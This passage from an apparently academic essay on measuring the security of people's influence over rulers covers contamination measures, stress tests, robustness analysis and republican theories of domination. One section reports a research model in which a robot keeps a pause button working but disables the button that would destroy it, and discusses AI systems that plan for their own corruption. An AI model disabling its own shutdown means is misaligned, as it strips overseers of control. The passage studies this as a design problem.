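| Probability that S is at least 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.16 | 0.56 |
| Contamination measure, e = 0.05 | 0.850 | 0.757 |
| Contamination measure, e = 0.20 | 0.653 | 0.701 |

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, use the same formula to prepare a program for conditions that differ from those it trained in. *Policy Gradient Method For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes the assumption that, with a small probability, nature can change what happens next in any way. In *Statistical Convergence of Transformer Encoder-Accelerated Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the program values what comes next at (1 − R) times the value of the situation it reached plus R times the value of the worst possible situation, where R corresponds to e.

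The crossing point doesn't depend much on the exact form of the error. *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty* (2021) points out that the contamination set lies inside a wider set, which contains every distribution reachable from the guess by moving at most a share e of the probability. In the wider set, all of that share can move from the sympathetic ruler to the hostile one. The petition then scores 0.916 − 1.4e and the vote 0.776 − 0.4e, so the lines cross at e = 0.14.

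### Planning for the worst plausible odds

The contamination measure belongs to a branch of mathematics called distributionally robust optimization, which Kuhn and colleagues present as a compromise between two older approaches. In *stochastic programming*, a planner trusts one set of probabilities and picks the option with the best average result. In *robust optimization*, she lists what might happen, ignores the probabilities and picks the option with the best worst case. In distributionally robust optimization, she lists the sets of probabilities that might be correct, which together form the *ambiguity set*. She then judges each option by its average result under the set least favourable to it, and picks the best.

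Both older approaches have weaknesses when applied to rulers. Planners who trust one set of probabilities tend to choose options that look good only because those probabilities are wrong, a problem known as the optimizer's curse. Someone comparing twenty constitutions by their mean S would tend to pick one whose worst rulers she had underestimated. Robust optimization can be too cautious because it treats every possibility alike, as when a single fanatic brought the binding vote down to 0.

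A planner can choose the ambiguity set in many ways. Herbert Scarf, whom Kuhn and colleagues credit with pioneering the approach in 1958, studied a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. Very different distributions can share a mean and variance, so an ambiguity set defined by these two values always includes some implausible distributions. More recent work often uses all the distributions within a certain distance of a reference distribution, and the planner can shrink that distance as she collects data.

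The lower-tail measure fits this scheme too. It belongs to a large class of risk measures, the *coherent* ones, and Kuhn and colleagues report a theorem that each of these equals the worst mean over some set of distributions. For the worst tenth, the set contains every distribution that gives no type of ruler more than ten times his guessed probability. The least favourable one for the petition gives the hostile ruler a probability of 0.2 and the self-interested ruler 0.8, and the mean is again 0.16. So the lower-tail measure also protects against wrong probabilities, but only if no true probability exceeds a fixed multiple of the guessed one. A type of ruler with a guessed probability of zero stays at zero however small the tail, whereas the contamination measure allows him a positive probability.

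Kuhn and colleagues connect the approach with *ambiguity aversion*, people's tendency to prefer known risks to unknown ones. In a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg, many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 blue balls than on one with an unknown mixture. Rhesus macaques show the same preference when offered gambles for juice. This evidence shows that caution about unknown odds is common, but not that it is wise. A better reason for caution here is that people who trust the wrong ruler may be unable to remove him.

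### The case for counting probabilities

List also considers a weaker version of republican freedom, in which the worlds where a person gets her way only need to be highly probable. This is a threshold measure with the threshold set at 1. It would make the republican paradox much easier to accept, because Greta's and Otto's freedoms conflict with unanimity only when the two have awkward preferences. If that happens on one evening in fifty, a constitution can respect both freedoms and unanimity on the other forty-nine. Dowding and van Hees's probabilistic view of freedom has the same advantage. List thinks liberals might accept the compromise but doubts that republicans would.

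Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer go further and argue that a theory of non-interference can account for what is bad about domination, as long as it includes the probability of interference. Moen's doctoral thesis, *The Republican Dilemma* (2020), explains how. Carter and Kramer measure a person's *overall freedom* by the combinations of actions open to her. If a boss will fire a worker for speaking at an election meeting, she can speak or keep her job, but not both. The likelier the boss is to carry out the threat, the more overall freedom she loses. Carter concludes that the non-interference and republican theories will imply the same conclusions about how free people are and which institutions would make them freer. Moen finds that this holds for Pettit's version of republicanism, because the protection Pettit asks for also increases overall freedom.

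Some republicans give probability a smaller role. Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, discusses young men from racial minorities in the United States and France who fear the police, and women in London who avoid jogging at dusk for fear of assault. Any one of them is unlikely to be attacked. Laborde argues that whether they are unfree, or just too anxious, depends on whether the attacker could count on other people's help. A slave's master can, because law and custom support him, so he dominates the slave no matter how likely he is to use his power. An opportunistic mugger can't if the law works, so he dominates nobody even if he sometimes gets away with it. A police officer whose colleagues may or may not cover for him falls in between. Laborde calls this *contingent domination*, and holds that people are unfree in proportion to the probability that the officer would have that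 support.

The probability in Laborde's account applies to the officer's capacity, and his disposition still doesn't count. One could treat rulers the same way. Suppose a hostile ruler could close the courts only if his colonels backed him, and there is a one in ten chance that they would. With the binding vote, S is 0 if they back him and 0.4 if they don't, so it averages 0.36 under the hostile ruler. One would then take the worst case over rulers as before. But the colonels' support depends on what they want. If they share control of the outcome, their goals should vary too, and the worst case falls back to 0. Laborde's account suggests asking whether the law and the army's own norms would let the ruler count on their support.

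Such probabilities are hard to estimate. The average citizen's risk is a poor guide to a young black man's, and it isn't obvious whether to use the risk for young men, young men from poor districts, or young men dressed in a certain way instead. Philosophers call this the *reference class problem*. Laborde therefore starts with what people at risk believe from their own experience and that of others they trust. Black American parents, for example, teach their children how to behave around the police. She adds that the evidence must not be false, so people can be wrong about their own risks, as women are if they fear strangers more than violence at home. In her view, then, fear of an unlikely attack can reflect the fact that the attacker might have backing.

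The probabilities for the next ruler raise the same question. They might come from this dynasty's kings, from all kings or from all rulers with an army this large. Two groups of citizens may have good evidence for different figures. Suppose people in the capital accept 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, but people in a province who remember the last king's massacres think 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15 are more realistic. With the province's figures, the petition's mean is 0.615 and the vote's is 0.69. A planner who puts both estimates in the ambiguity set and takes the lower mean for each institution would choose the vote without having to decide which group is right.

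### Kindness that passes for influence

A republican would object that these measures count a ruler's goodwill as the people's influence. Suppose a school that teaches princes to be gentle changes the probabilities to 0.99, 0.008 and 0.002. All four measures rise, even though S(d) stays the same under every ruler.

| Measure | Petition, before | Petition, after | Vote, before | Vote, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
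| Mean | 0.916 | 0.992 | 0.776 | 0.798 |
| Probability that S is at least 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.998 |
| Mean of the worst tenth | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| Contamination measure, e = 0.20 | 0.653 | 0.713 | 0.701 | 0.718 |

The lower-tail measure changes the most, even though it seems cautious. The petition now scores higher than the vote on it, because sympathetic rulers now make up most of the worst tenth. The vote still scores higher on the threshold measure, but by less than 0.01.

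Only the contamination measure limits how much a ruler's kindness can raise a score. Even if the next ruler were certain to be sympathetic, the petition would score at most 1 − 1.4e, while the vote would score 0.8 − 0.4e, so the vote would score higher for any e above 0.2.

The limit holds only if e stays the same, though. Planners normally shrink the ambiguity set as evidence comes in, so after forty years of granted petitions a statistician would lower e, and the petition's score would rise towards 1. A republican would have to keep e fixed however well rulers behaved. e would then represent how much secure influence matters compared with influence people can merely expect, rather than doubt about the probabilities. Fixing e is no more arbitrary than choosing which rulers to include for the worst case, though people who prefer probabilities may find it arbitrary.

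Pettit also makes his flattery objection to theories like Carter and Kramer's. Moen defends them with an example of Kramer's. Barry, a bully, won't let Ernest eat an apple until Ernest has grovelled. Ernest was free all along to eat the apple after grovelling, so grovelling doesn't give him a new freedom. Having to grovel also reduces his overall freedom, whether or not he does it, because he can't both eat the apple and keep his dignity.

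This seems right about Ernest, but it doesn't fully protect the mean of S(d) from flattery. Even if each disposition describes a ruler before anyone flatters him, flattery can still affect the probabilities. If observers estimate those probabilities from the conduct of past rulers who were flattered every day, sympathetic rulers will look more common than they are.

The reply also doesn't cover a master who lets his slave do anything he likes without having to flatter him. Moen accepts that such a slave might have more overall freedom than a very poor citizen, though republicans would still call him unfree. He argues that to defend that judgement, republicans must demand protection even where interference is very unlikely, and accept that people will have fewer options as a result. He compares this with insurance, where people give something up to avoid a gamble. On the original probabilities,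 people give up 0.916 − 0.776 = 0.14 in mean influence for the vote's security. Whether the security is worth that loss depends on how much they mind living by somebody's permission, which the probabilities don't measure.

### An AI system that measures human power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, propose AI systems that aim to increase and preserve human power, which requires a way to measure it. The system doesn't try to find out what people actually want. It considers a wide range of goals a person might have, each of them a set of states the world could be in, and predicts how the person would act if she had that goal. C is the probability that she would attain it, with a discount for delay. Her power, in bits, is

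I = log₂(sum of C² over all the goals).

Someone who is certain to attain whichever of k goals she chooses has log₂ k bits of power. An exponent above 1 makes reliable options count for more, so a choice between two certain outcomes gives more power than a choice between two coin tosses. Heitzig and Potham argue that 2 is a natural value.

Like S(d), this measure tests whether the outcome follows when people want something different. If we treat the majority in the barracks example as one person with two possible goals, and ignore delay, the petition scores 1 bit under the sympathetic ruler, −0.24 under the self-interested one and −2.47 under the hostile one. The vote scores 0.70, 0.36 and −0.03. Under the hostile ruler, the petition therefore scores far worse than the vote, whereas mutual information was equal for the two. Unlike S(d), this measure also penalizes uncertainty. People get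 0 bits under a ruler who always builds the hospital and −1 under one who tosses a coin, although S is 0 under both.

Heitzig and Potham then combine these figures across people, times and possible futures, giving extra weight to low values at each stage. At one setting, for example, raising three other people's power from one bit to any level can't make up for reducing one person's from one bit to none. For uncertain futures, the simplest version of their formula takes −log₂ of the mean of 2^(−I). With probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the petition gets 0.61 bits and the vote 0.65, whereas a plain mean of the bits would put the petition ahead, 0.83 to 0.65. But if the sympathetic ruler's probability rises to 0.99 as before, the petition scores higher even on their formula, 0.96 to 0.69, so risk aversion is evidently not enough to prevent a ruler's reliable kindness from being counted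 as influence.

A more basic difficulty arises when the system itself is the controller, because it calculates people's power on the assumption that it will keep trying to empower them. People could then score very highly just because the machine is helpful. To reduce people's dependence on the system, Heitzig and Potham suggest forcing it to assume a small chance of turning into an agent that acts at random or even minimizes human power. In an appendix, they outline a method in which designers add to the system's model of the world either a rate at which it stops working or a rate at which it becomes permanently corrupt. The calculations treat human power as negative after corruption, so the system plans for a possible future self that works against people.

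This is close to the contamination model, with the AI system in the ruler's place. A power-minimizing agent resembles the worst disposition in D, while a random agent is a much milder assumption. A ruler who tosses a coin gives an S of 0, but the hostile ruler lowers the petition's S to −0.4. The chance of corruption also accumulates. At 2% a year, it reaches about 15% after eight years, roughly the weight at which the vote overtook the petition.

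A system that planned for its own corruption would have a reason to give people means of control that work without its cooperation. In one of the paper's small mathematical models, a robot can enable or disable a button that pauses it and another that destroys it. In most cases it leaves the pause button working but disables the destroy button, because people who used it would permanently lose the robot's help. Heitzig and Potham don't work out how assuming possible corruption would change this, but it should make the destroy button more valuable, since people who can destroy a corrupt robot keep whatever power they have without it. How often the robot would then leave the button working depends on the assumed rate of corruption and on how much its help is worth. The designers would also have to prevent the robot from lowering that rate as it observes its own good behaviour, or it would end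 up taking its goodwill for granted again.

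## What stress tests can and cannot show

Calculating either worst-case influence or an average requires S(d) for every disposition in D, and nobody has all those figures for a real country. In a *stress test*, the tester chooses a finite number of dispositions from D, measures S(d) for each, and checks whether any score falls below the threshold t.

### Passing and failing

The lowest score in a test can't be below the worst-case influence W, because every tested disposition belongs to D, but it can be well above W. Suppose t is 0.5, and someone tests the petition (S = 1 − 1.4h) under rulers with hostility h of 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The scores are 1.0, 0.86, 0.72 and 0.58, so the petition passes every time. If D also includes the self-interested ruler, whose hostility is 0.5, the petition fails the requirement, because its S under him is 0.3. Passing any number of tests therefore doesn't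 establish that influence is secure, though a single failure shows that it isn't.

This reasoning assumes that the scores are exact, but real scores contain errors. A tester might estimate S for each of twenty rulers from 100 decisions, half on questions where the majority wanted x and half where it wanted y. If the true S is 0.5 under all twenty, each estimate will typically be off by about 0.09, and the lowest of the twenty will average about 0.34. A tester who treated that lowest estimate as exact would report a weakness that doesn't exist. Testing the lowest-scoring ruler again on new decisions would guard against this mistake.

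A pass can prove more if the tester knows something about how S behaves between the tested dispositions. If S only ever falls as hostility rises, one test of the most hostile ruler in D gives W exactly. A weaker assumption, that S never changes by more than 1.4 per unit of hostility, also helps. If tests of the binding vote at hostility 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 give 0.8, 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, S might dip between the last two tests, but it can't fall below 0.275 anywhere in the range. This assumption fails for a ruler with an army, because S can drop to 0 all at once when he becomes willing to close the courts.

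### Random draws and chosen cases

A tester can also learn about untested dispositions by choosing the tested ones at random. Suppose 5% of the rulers in a population would fail the test. The chance that sixty independent random draws would all miss them is 0.95⁶⁰, about 0.046. After sixty passes in a row, the tester can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the population would fail. Lowering the limit to 1% takes 299 passes, and lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000.

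The figure applies only to the population the tester sampled. Sixty passes by hereditary kings set no limit on the failure rate for a general who seizes the throne. The draws must also be independent, so sixty princes with the same tutor provide much less evidence than sixty independent draws. The population can also change in response to the institution, since courts known to be easy to defeat will attract people who want to defeat them.

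A low failure rate also does not limit how bad the failures can be. Even after sixty passes, S could be −1 under the remaining 5% of rulers, which would make W −1.

Hand-picked cases don't justify any such percentage, because they aren't a random sample from any population. But they can be much better than random samples at finding failures. If one ruler in a hundred would break the courts, a random sample of sixty has a 55% chance of including none of them. Someone who knows what kind of ruler breaks courts can test that kind directly. Testing is also limited by what experimenters can vary. They can change an AI system's goals and run the same test again, but they can't do this with a king.

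### The mildest change that breaks influence

A *reverse stress test* starts from a failure and looks for the mildest change of disposition that would cause it. With t at 0.5, the limits already calculated show that the petition fails at a hostility of about 0.36 and the binding vote at about 0.75. The sympathetic ruler's attitude would have to harden about twice as far to break the binding vote as to break the petition.

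People can use this method without agreeing on D beforehand. One citizen may think the next ruler's hostility could reach 0.5, while another fears 0.7. Both can see from the breaking points that the petition might fail and the vote wouldn't.

The mildest change is harder to identify when rulers differ in several ways. Suppose a hostile ruler can wear down the courts if he is patient, so that the vote's S is 0.8 − 0.4h − 0.4hq, where q is his patience on a scale from 0 to 1. Hostility alone still breaks the vote at 0.75, but patience alone never does, because a patient ruler who likes his people has no reason to wear down the courts. A hostility of 0.59 with a patience of 0.27 also breaks the vote, at a straight-line distance of only 0.65 from a sympathetic and impatient ruler. Varying one trait at a time would miss this combination. Whether it is the milder change depends on how large a full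 unit of patience is compared with a full unit of hostility, which can't be determined from the formula for S.

### Plausible and severe scenarios

Banks have a similar problem when choosing which disasters to test against. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for banks, requires stress scenarios to be plausible and severe, and to suggest ways to reduce risk. Breuer, Jandačka and colleagues (2009) try to make these requirements precise in *How to Find Plausible, Severe, and Useful Stress Scenarios*. They warn that a tester may overlook a harmful scenario because it has never happened, or choose one so far-fetched that managers don't know whether to act on the result.

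They measure plausibility with the *Mahalanobis distance*:

Maha(r) = √((r − μ)ᵀ Cov⁻¹ (r − μ)).

Here r lists the values of a scenario's risk factors, such as GDP and interest rates, μ lists their expected values, and Cov contains their variances and correlations. The result is roughly the number of standard deviations between the scenario and the expected one, and it is smaller if the factors move together as they usually do. Breuer and colleagues set a maximum distance and have a computer search for the most harmful scenario within that distance.

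In the main example, a bank has lent the equivalent of a million euros in Swiss francs and expects a profit of about 16,000 euros. A tester might pick the scenario in which GDP shrinks by 3%, which is 5.42 standard deviations from the expected value. For the riskier of two groups of borrowers, that scenario lowers the expected profit only to 15,950 euros. But the worst scenario at the same distance turns it into a loss of 98,101 euros, more than the capital that regulators require the bank to hold against these loans. The main danger is the exchange rate, because if the franc rises, the borrowers owe more in euros and more of them default.

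A test can therefore be extreme and still miss the danger. The binding vote might hold in a test against an extremely greedy king, although a moderately devout king who thought the courts blasphemous would break it. The worst scenario also depends on what is being tested. For loans in euros, the greatest danger was a fall in GDP, not the exchange rate. A comparison of two institutions should likewise test each against the rulers who are worst for it, because a single list of tyrants may happen to favour one of them.

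Testing only small changes can also lead a bank to guard against the wrong danger. For the safer borrowers, the worst scenario within four standard deviations was a weaker franc, which slightly reduced the value of the bank's margin and left a profit of 13,859 euros. Within six, it was a much stronger franc, which caused a loss of 135,203 euros.

Combinations of factors also mattered, as in the example of the patient ruler. For the riskier borrowers, at four standard deviations, the exchange rate alone produced 65.3% of the worst-case loss, while interest rates and GDP on their own produced less than 1% between them. The remaining third appeared only when the factors moved together.

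Breuer and colleagues also prove that when a tester fixes one factor, the most plausible scenario sets the other factors to their expected values given that factor. Similarly, if hostile rulers usually lie and bear grudges, a tester who imagines one shouldn't assume he is as honest and patient as the sympathetic ruler.

The distance cannot be estimated for rulers in the same way. Economists can estimate variances and correlations from past data on GDP and exchange rates, but nobody has comparable data on the characters of rulers, let alone of rulers unlike any in the past. Putting a figure in standard deviations on a guess about a future king would be misleading. It is more honest to report the lowest S for several ranges of hostility and let readers judge how far the range should extend.

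| Hostility up to | Lowest S, petition | Lowest S, binding vote |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 0.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | −0.40 | 0.40 |

### Agreement among models

These tests check whether people's influence survives a change of ruler. It is also worth checking whether the conclusion holds under a different measure of influence or a different D. Both properties are called robustness. *Invariance and Distinctions Within Causation*, a blog post, uses "robustness" as another name for invariance, a feature of causal relations in the world. But *robustness analysis* in science usually means deriving the same result from several different models. Woodward warns in *Some varieties of robustness* (2006) that considerations supporting one notion of robustness may not support another.

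A conclusion about people's influence can be robust even when that influence is fragile. For example, every reasonable model of rulers may imply that petitions stop working under a hostile one. Conversely, a vote may work under nearly every ruler, but analysts who model the courts differently may disagree about whether it does.

The biologist Richard Levins gave robustness analysis its best-known defence in 1966. Every model contains simplifications, but if models with different simplifications give the same result, the simplifications are less likely to be responsible for it. *Going Outside the Model* (Bycroft 2010) quotes Levins's slogan that "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". The philosopher William Wimsatt developed the idea in 1981 and, like Levins, thought robustness gives us some reason to believe a result.

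Lehtinen's *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness* discusses a standard example, Alfred Lotka and Vito Volterra's model of predators and prey. The model implies that killing both species at the same proportional rate leaves more prey and fewer predators. A wartime lull in fishing should do the opposite, which would explain why predators became more abundant in the Adriatic during the First World War. The original model assumed that prey couldn't hide. Later modellers let them hide and derived the same result. In all these models, extra prey help the predators to multiply, while extra predators reduce the prey.

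In *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, Orzack and Sober (1993) objected that agreement of this kind proves little. If one of the models is known to be true, anything they all imply must be true. But if all of them are false, or nobody knows whether any is adequate, they may agree only because they share a mistake.

Michael Weisberg and other defenders of robustness analysis reply that agreement among models supports the claim that the result will normally follow if the structure they share is present. Modellers need evidence about fish to tell whether real populations have that structure. Lehtinen accepts that agreement among models adds no direct empirical evidence for the result. But it does help modellers find out which assumptions the result depends on. When they derive the result without assuming that prey can't hide, they learn that it doesn't depend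 on that assumption, and can be more confident that it depends on the shared structure.

Orzack, Sober and McLoone raised a further objection in 2025. They argued that a derivation is a logical truth, and standard probability theory assigns logical truths a probability of 1 from the start, so a new derivation can't change anyone's confidence. Lehtinen replies that this holds only for reasoners who already know every logical consequence of their assumptions. That seems right, since modellers would otherwise have no reason to do the derivations. But the reply applies only to what modellers learn about their models, and the original objection still applies to conclusions about the world.

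With the probabilities from the earlier example, the binding vote beats the petition on worst-case influence, on the threshold measure, on the mean of the worst tenth, and on the contamination measure with e at 0.2. All four calculations use the same values of S(d), so their agreement is weaker support than it looks. Suppose the courts would give way to any ruler who pressured them, so that the vote's S was 0.2 under the self-interested ruler and −0.5 under the hostile one. The vote would then lose its lead on all four measures. A fifth measure based on the original values wouldn't reveal the error.

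The agreement among the four measures is useful if people accept the values of S(d) and disagree only about which of the four is right. This is the favourable case that Orzack and Sober allow, because one of the four is adequate by assumption and the vote wins on all of them. But anyone who thinks the plain mean might be right can't rely on this agreement, because the petition scores higher on that measure.

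Varying the measure also helps in the way Lehtinen describes. The petition wins on the mean but loses to the vote on measures that give bad rulers more weight, so the vote's advantage must come from how well it holds up under those rulers. The next question is therefore whether the courts would resist a hostile ruler, and trying more measures cannot answer it.

Some results of changing D are guaranteed, because adding dispositions to D can lower W but never raise it. An institution that passes over a large set will also pass over every smaller set inside it, and one that fails over a small set will also fail over every larger set that contains it, so these results are not extra evidence. The ranking of two institutions can change, however. The vote overtakes the petition on W once D extends past a hostility of 0.2.

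### Leaders who died in office

All of these calculations need real values of S(d), which have to come from observing different rulers. Deaths in office are useful because they can change the ruler at a moment nobody chose. *Do Leaders Matter?* (Jones and Olken, 2005) used them to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. Comparing growth before and after every change of leader would be misleading, because the economy affects whether leaders win re-election or face coups. But the timing of a heart attack or a plane crash is close to random, like the result of a very close election in the House study by Lee and colleagues.

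Jones and Olken collected data on 1,108 leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000. Of the 105 who died in office, they excluded 28 who were assassinated, because economic trouble might have motivated the killers. They could use 57 of the remaining 77. For each one, they compared average economic growth in the five years before the death with the five years after, leaving out the year of the death.

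Changes in growth around these deaths had a variance 31% higher than ordinary fluctuations would produce. If leaders made no difference, a result at least this extreme would occur about 6% of the time according to one statistical test, and about 2% according to another, which ranked each change against changes in other years in the same country. The evidence was stronger for the 47 leaders who had ruled for at least two years, for whom the figures were about 4% and 0.4%. When Jones and Olken pretended that the deaths had happened five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes.

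They estimate that a leader one standard deviation better than another adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth, assuming that successive leaders are no more alike than leaders picked at random. But growth did not change on average after a leader died; some successors did better and others did worse.

The effect came from autocracies. Around the deaths of 29 autocrats, the variance of changes in growth was 62% higher than normal, while around the deaths of 22 democratic leaders it was exactly normal. Among autocrats, the effect was strong for the nine who ruled without political parties, but Jones and Olken detected none for the fifteen whose countries had parties. Inflation also changed after autocrats died, but not after democratic leaders died. These subgroups are small, but the results fit the view that leaders matter most where institutions constrain them least.

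*Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) later estimated the growth contribution of each leader since 1950. It found that few of the contributions were statistically significant and concluded that it is difficult to know which leaders are good for growth. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because leaders can matter in general even if the data are too noisy to identify the good ones. But it makes growth figures a poor basis for sorting past rulers into good and bad and then testing an institution under each.

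Jones and Olken's results show that outcomes depend on who rules, but not that people's *influence* does. Growth can't separate the two, because nearly everybody wants it under every ruler. Their measure of a leader's quality also covers anything that affects growth, including skill. A kind but incompetent king may ruin the economy, and if a more competent one succeeds him, growth will change because of the new king's skill, not his aims.

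The absence of an effect in democracies doesn't prove secure influence either. Jones and Olken point out that their tests can't detect leaders' effects if successors closely resemble the leaders they replace, as when a deputy takes over and continues the same policies. Leaders would also show no effect in a state whose officials ignored both the public and the president, but its people's S would be 0.

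With a yes-or-no decision, a large effect of leaders puts an upper limit on W, because probabilities can't go below 0. If a change of ruler lowers the probability of building a hospital that the majority wants from 0.9 to 0.2, S under the second ruler is at most 0.2. A small effect doesn't limit W in a comparable way.

To show that responsiveness depends on the ruler, researchers would need to know what people wanted on many separate questions before and after each ruler's death, and what the government did about each one. They could then estimate S for both periods and check whether it changed more than it usually does in that country over a similar length of time. The questions would have to include some on which the majority wanted change and some on which it didn't. People's wishes would also have to vary for reasons that don't sway the ruler directly, and the courts, the army and the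 treasury would have to stay much the same.

One ruler's death wouldn't provide enough evidence. With 100 decisions under each ruler, a fall in S from 0.6 to 0.4 would have a standard error of about 0.12, so chance could easily account for it. Researchers would need to combine data from many deaths, but they couldn't just average the changes, because some successors will listen more than their predecessors and others less, and those changes would offset each other. As with growth, they would have to check whether the changes were unusually large in either direction. They could then compare countries where courts and parliaments constrain the ruler with countries where little does. The hardest part would be finding trustworthy polls in autocracies, where people have the most reason to hide what they want.

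## Choosing which dispositions a ruler might have

Even someone with perfect records of how past rulers responded to their people would have to decide which future rulers the people's influence must withstand. So far, the disposition set D has contained only a few invented rulers, and adding one fanatic was enough to make the binding vote rate no higher than having no say. Anyone applying the requirement therefore needs a rule for deciding which rulers belong in D, and the two obvious rules both fail.

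### A set that is too small or too large

1. People's influence is secure only if S(d) reaches the threshold t under every disposition in D.
2. If D contains only likely dispositions, a reliably kind master passes.
3. The influence of a reliably kind master's slave isn't secure, so D must also contain some unlikely dispositions.
4. If D contains every combination of dispositions that people could have, it includes some in which the ruler, the judges, the police and the crowd outside all turn against somebody.
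5. No institution can protect anyone against all of them, because institutions work only if people operate them.
6. With this larger D, nobody's influence is secure, and the requirement can't tell a citizen from a slave.

Weighting dispositions by their probability is one way to reject the third premise, but then a ruler's kindness counts as his people's influence. Anyone who doesn't accept that needs a rule for choosing dispositions that includes the cruel master but excludes the universal conspiracy.

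### Three masters and a slave

The best-known defence of the fifth premise is Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017). Simpson starts from two of Pettit's claims. The first is that a power to interfere stops being dominating only if something outside the powerful person's will controls it. Even a sincere belief that interference is wrong isn't enough, since people sometimes act against their beliefs. The second claim is that citizens control the state through their readiness to resist it by voting, protest, civil disobedience and ultimately revolution.

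Simpson then imagines a slave with three masters. None is strong enough to interfere alone, but any two could interfere together. In one version, one master is eager to interfere and the other two refuse out of kindness. The slave is at the mercy of each kind master, because either could change his mind and join in. In the other, all three are kind, so two would have to change their minds. Simpson argues that the masters still dominate the slave, because he still has good reason to flatter them and only their goodwill protects him. Pettit doesn't accept goodwill as protection when there is one master.

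A more realistic case involves a Dalit, a member of the group that India's caste system treats as untouchable, who takes water from a well that upper-caste villagers also use. Mobs have lynched Dalits for this within living memory. This man is strong and carries a knife, so he could fight off any one villager but not several. Now suppose that every villager comes to reject the caste system. He fills his bucket without fear, but only the villagers' beliefs have changed. If those beliefs don't count as protection, the villagers dominate him as much as before. By that standard, everyone who lives among other people is dominated, including kings and generals.

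Pettit could answer that only a single agent can dominate. This answer fits a test Kolodny had suggested, in which we imagine that one person wants to interfere, keep everyone else's will as it is, and see whether the interference happens. By this test, if all three masters are kind, none of them dominates the slave. But no citizen can overthrow a government alone, so the test would also imply that the people have no power over the state. Simpson thinks groups clearly can have powers that their members lack. For example, three officials who must turn their keys at the same instant to launch a nuclear strike have the power to launch it only as a group.

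He therefore adds a test for groups, in which all the members want to interfere by acting together and everyone else's will stays the same. By this test, the people have power over the state, but the kind masters also have power over the slave, and the villagers over the Dalit. Republicans must either accept all of these powers, in which case other people dominate everyone, or reject them all, in which case the state dominates everyone.

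Simpson concludes that freedom has to rely partly on civic virtue, and that people with enough self-restraint don't threaten anyone's freedom. This may be an acceptable view of freedom, but it would defeat the purpose of a measure of secure influence. If the villagers' virtue counts as protection, it seems a master's virtue should too.

### When a group has an ability

Lovett and Pettit accept most of Simpson's argument. They agree that self-restraint doesn't end domination, and that domination would be inescapable if every group that might act together already had the power to do so. They deny that every such group has this power, because would-be attackers, like the jogger's neighbours, must also know each other's wishes and share a plan. They call a group a *capable* team if it would meet these conditions as soon as its members formed the wish. Simpson doesn't describe his masters in enough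 detail to settle whether they are a capable team.

This reply works better for villages than for three masters. Lovett and Pettit grant that so few people could easily learn each other's wishes and make a plan, and that the slave might well fear them. They classify this as a risk that the masters will acquire a power, not as a power they already have. But masters who need only a short conversation should count as already having the power, like the president who needs only to sign a decree. A villager who secretly still believes in caste has a harder task, because he would have to find out who agrees with him, and asking the wrong person could make him an outcast.

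Lovett and Pettit also think that a people can be able to resist its government without being able to attack individuals. Citizens who remember earlier protests expect others to join them if the government cancels an election, and civic groups are ready to organize the protests. Nobody expects others to join an attack on a random neighbour, and the same civic groups would probably oppose anyone who suggested one. Lovett and Pettit admit that even resistance may be impossible where the government intimidates its citizens or the citizens don't care. Their argument is less reassuring for members of unpopular minorities, such as the Black customer in their example of a segregated café, because such people aren't random neighbours. Simpson responded in *Freedom and Trust* (2019).

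*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) uses game theory to explain why a shared wish isn't enough. In its model, applied to the well, two villagers can keep the Dalit away only by acting together. Each villager loses c by acting and gains v if he is kept away. The payoffs below assume c is 1 and v is 5.

| | Other villager acts | Other villager stays out |
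|---|---|---|
| Villager acts | 4 | −1 |
| Villager stays out | 0 | 0 |

Each villager does best by doing what he expects the other to do, so the game has two *equilibria*, outcomes in which neither villager could do better by changing only his own action. In one, both act whenever they care enough. In the other, neither ever acts, even if v rises from 5 to 5,000, because a villager who acts alone achieves nothing.

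On Ingham and Lovett's definition, a group has the ability to frustrate someone's choice only if two conditions hold: the person would give way if all the members acted, and all the members would act if each cared enough. One master with a whip normally meets both conditions. A group in the second equilibrium meets only the first. If all the villagers believe that everyone rejects caste, and each privately changes his mind, nobody will act because nobody expects help. But if everyone knows that villagers generally enforce caste, the villagers can dominate the Dalit even on a day when the only people near the well happen to reject caste.

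The model is useful for measuring influence because it separates goals from circumstances. The value v describes what a person wants, while c describes what he would lose by acting. Ingham and Lovett vary v but hold circumstances and the villagers' expectations fixed. Holding expectations fixed is reasonable for a sudden change in what the villagers want, but less so for a lasting one. Villagers who believed in caste again would start hinting at it, and within a few years each might expect the others' support.

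Laws can therefore protect people by preventing a group from coordinating. All the firms in a competitive market could harm a customer by cutting production together, but each would do so only if it expected the others to follow. Ingham and Lovett argue that laws against price-fixing stop firms from arranging this joint action, even though it remains possible. Difficulty coordinating can also leave a people powerless. Subjects of Europe's old monarchies could have controlled their rulers by threatening revolution, but they normally lacked the means to coordinate one.

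### The general's missiles

None of these replies helps with a power that one person can use alone. In 2003, the philosopher Gerald Gaus imagined a former Soviet general in Ukraine who kept a battery of nuclear missiles through the 1990s "for old times' sake" and maintained them as a hobby. The general never threatened anybody, and Gaus had never heard of him. Gaus thought it absurd to say that the general made him less free, or that Gaus became freer when the general gave up the missiles.

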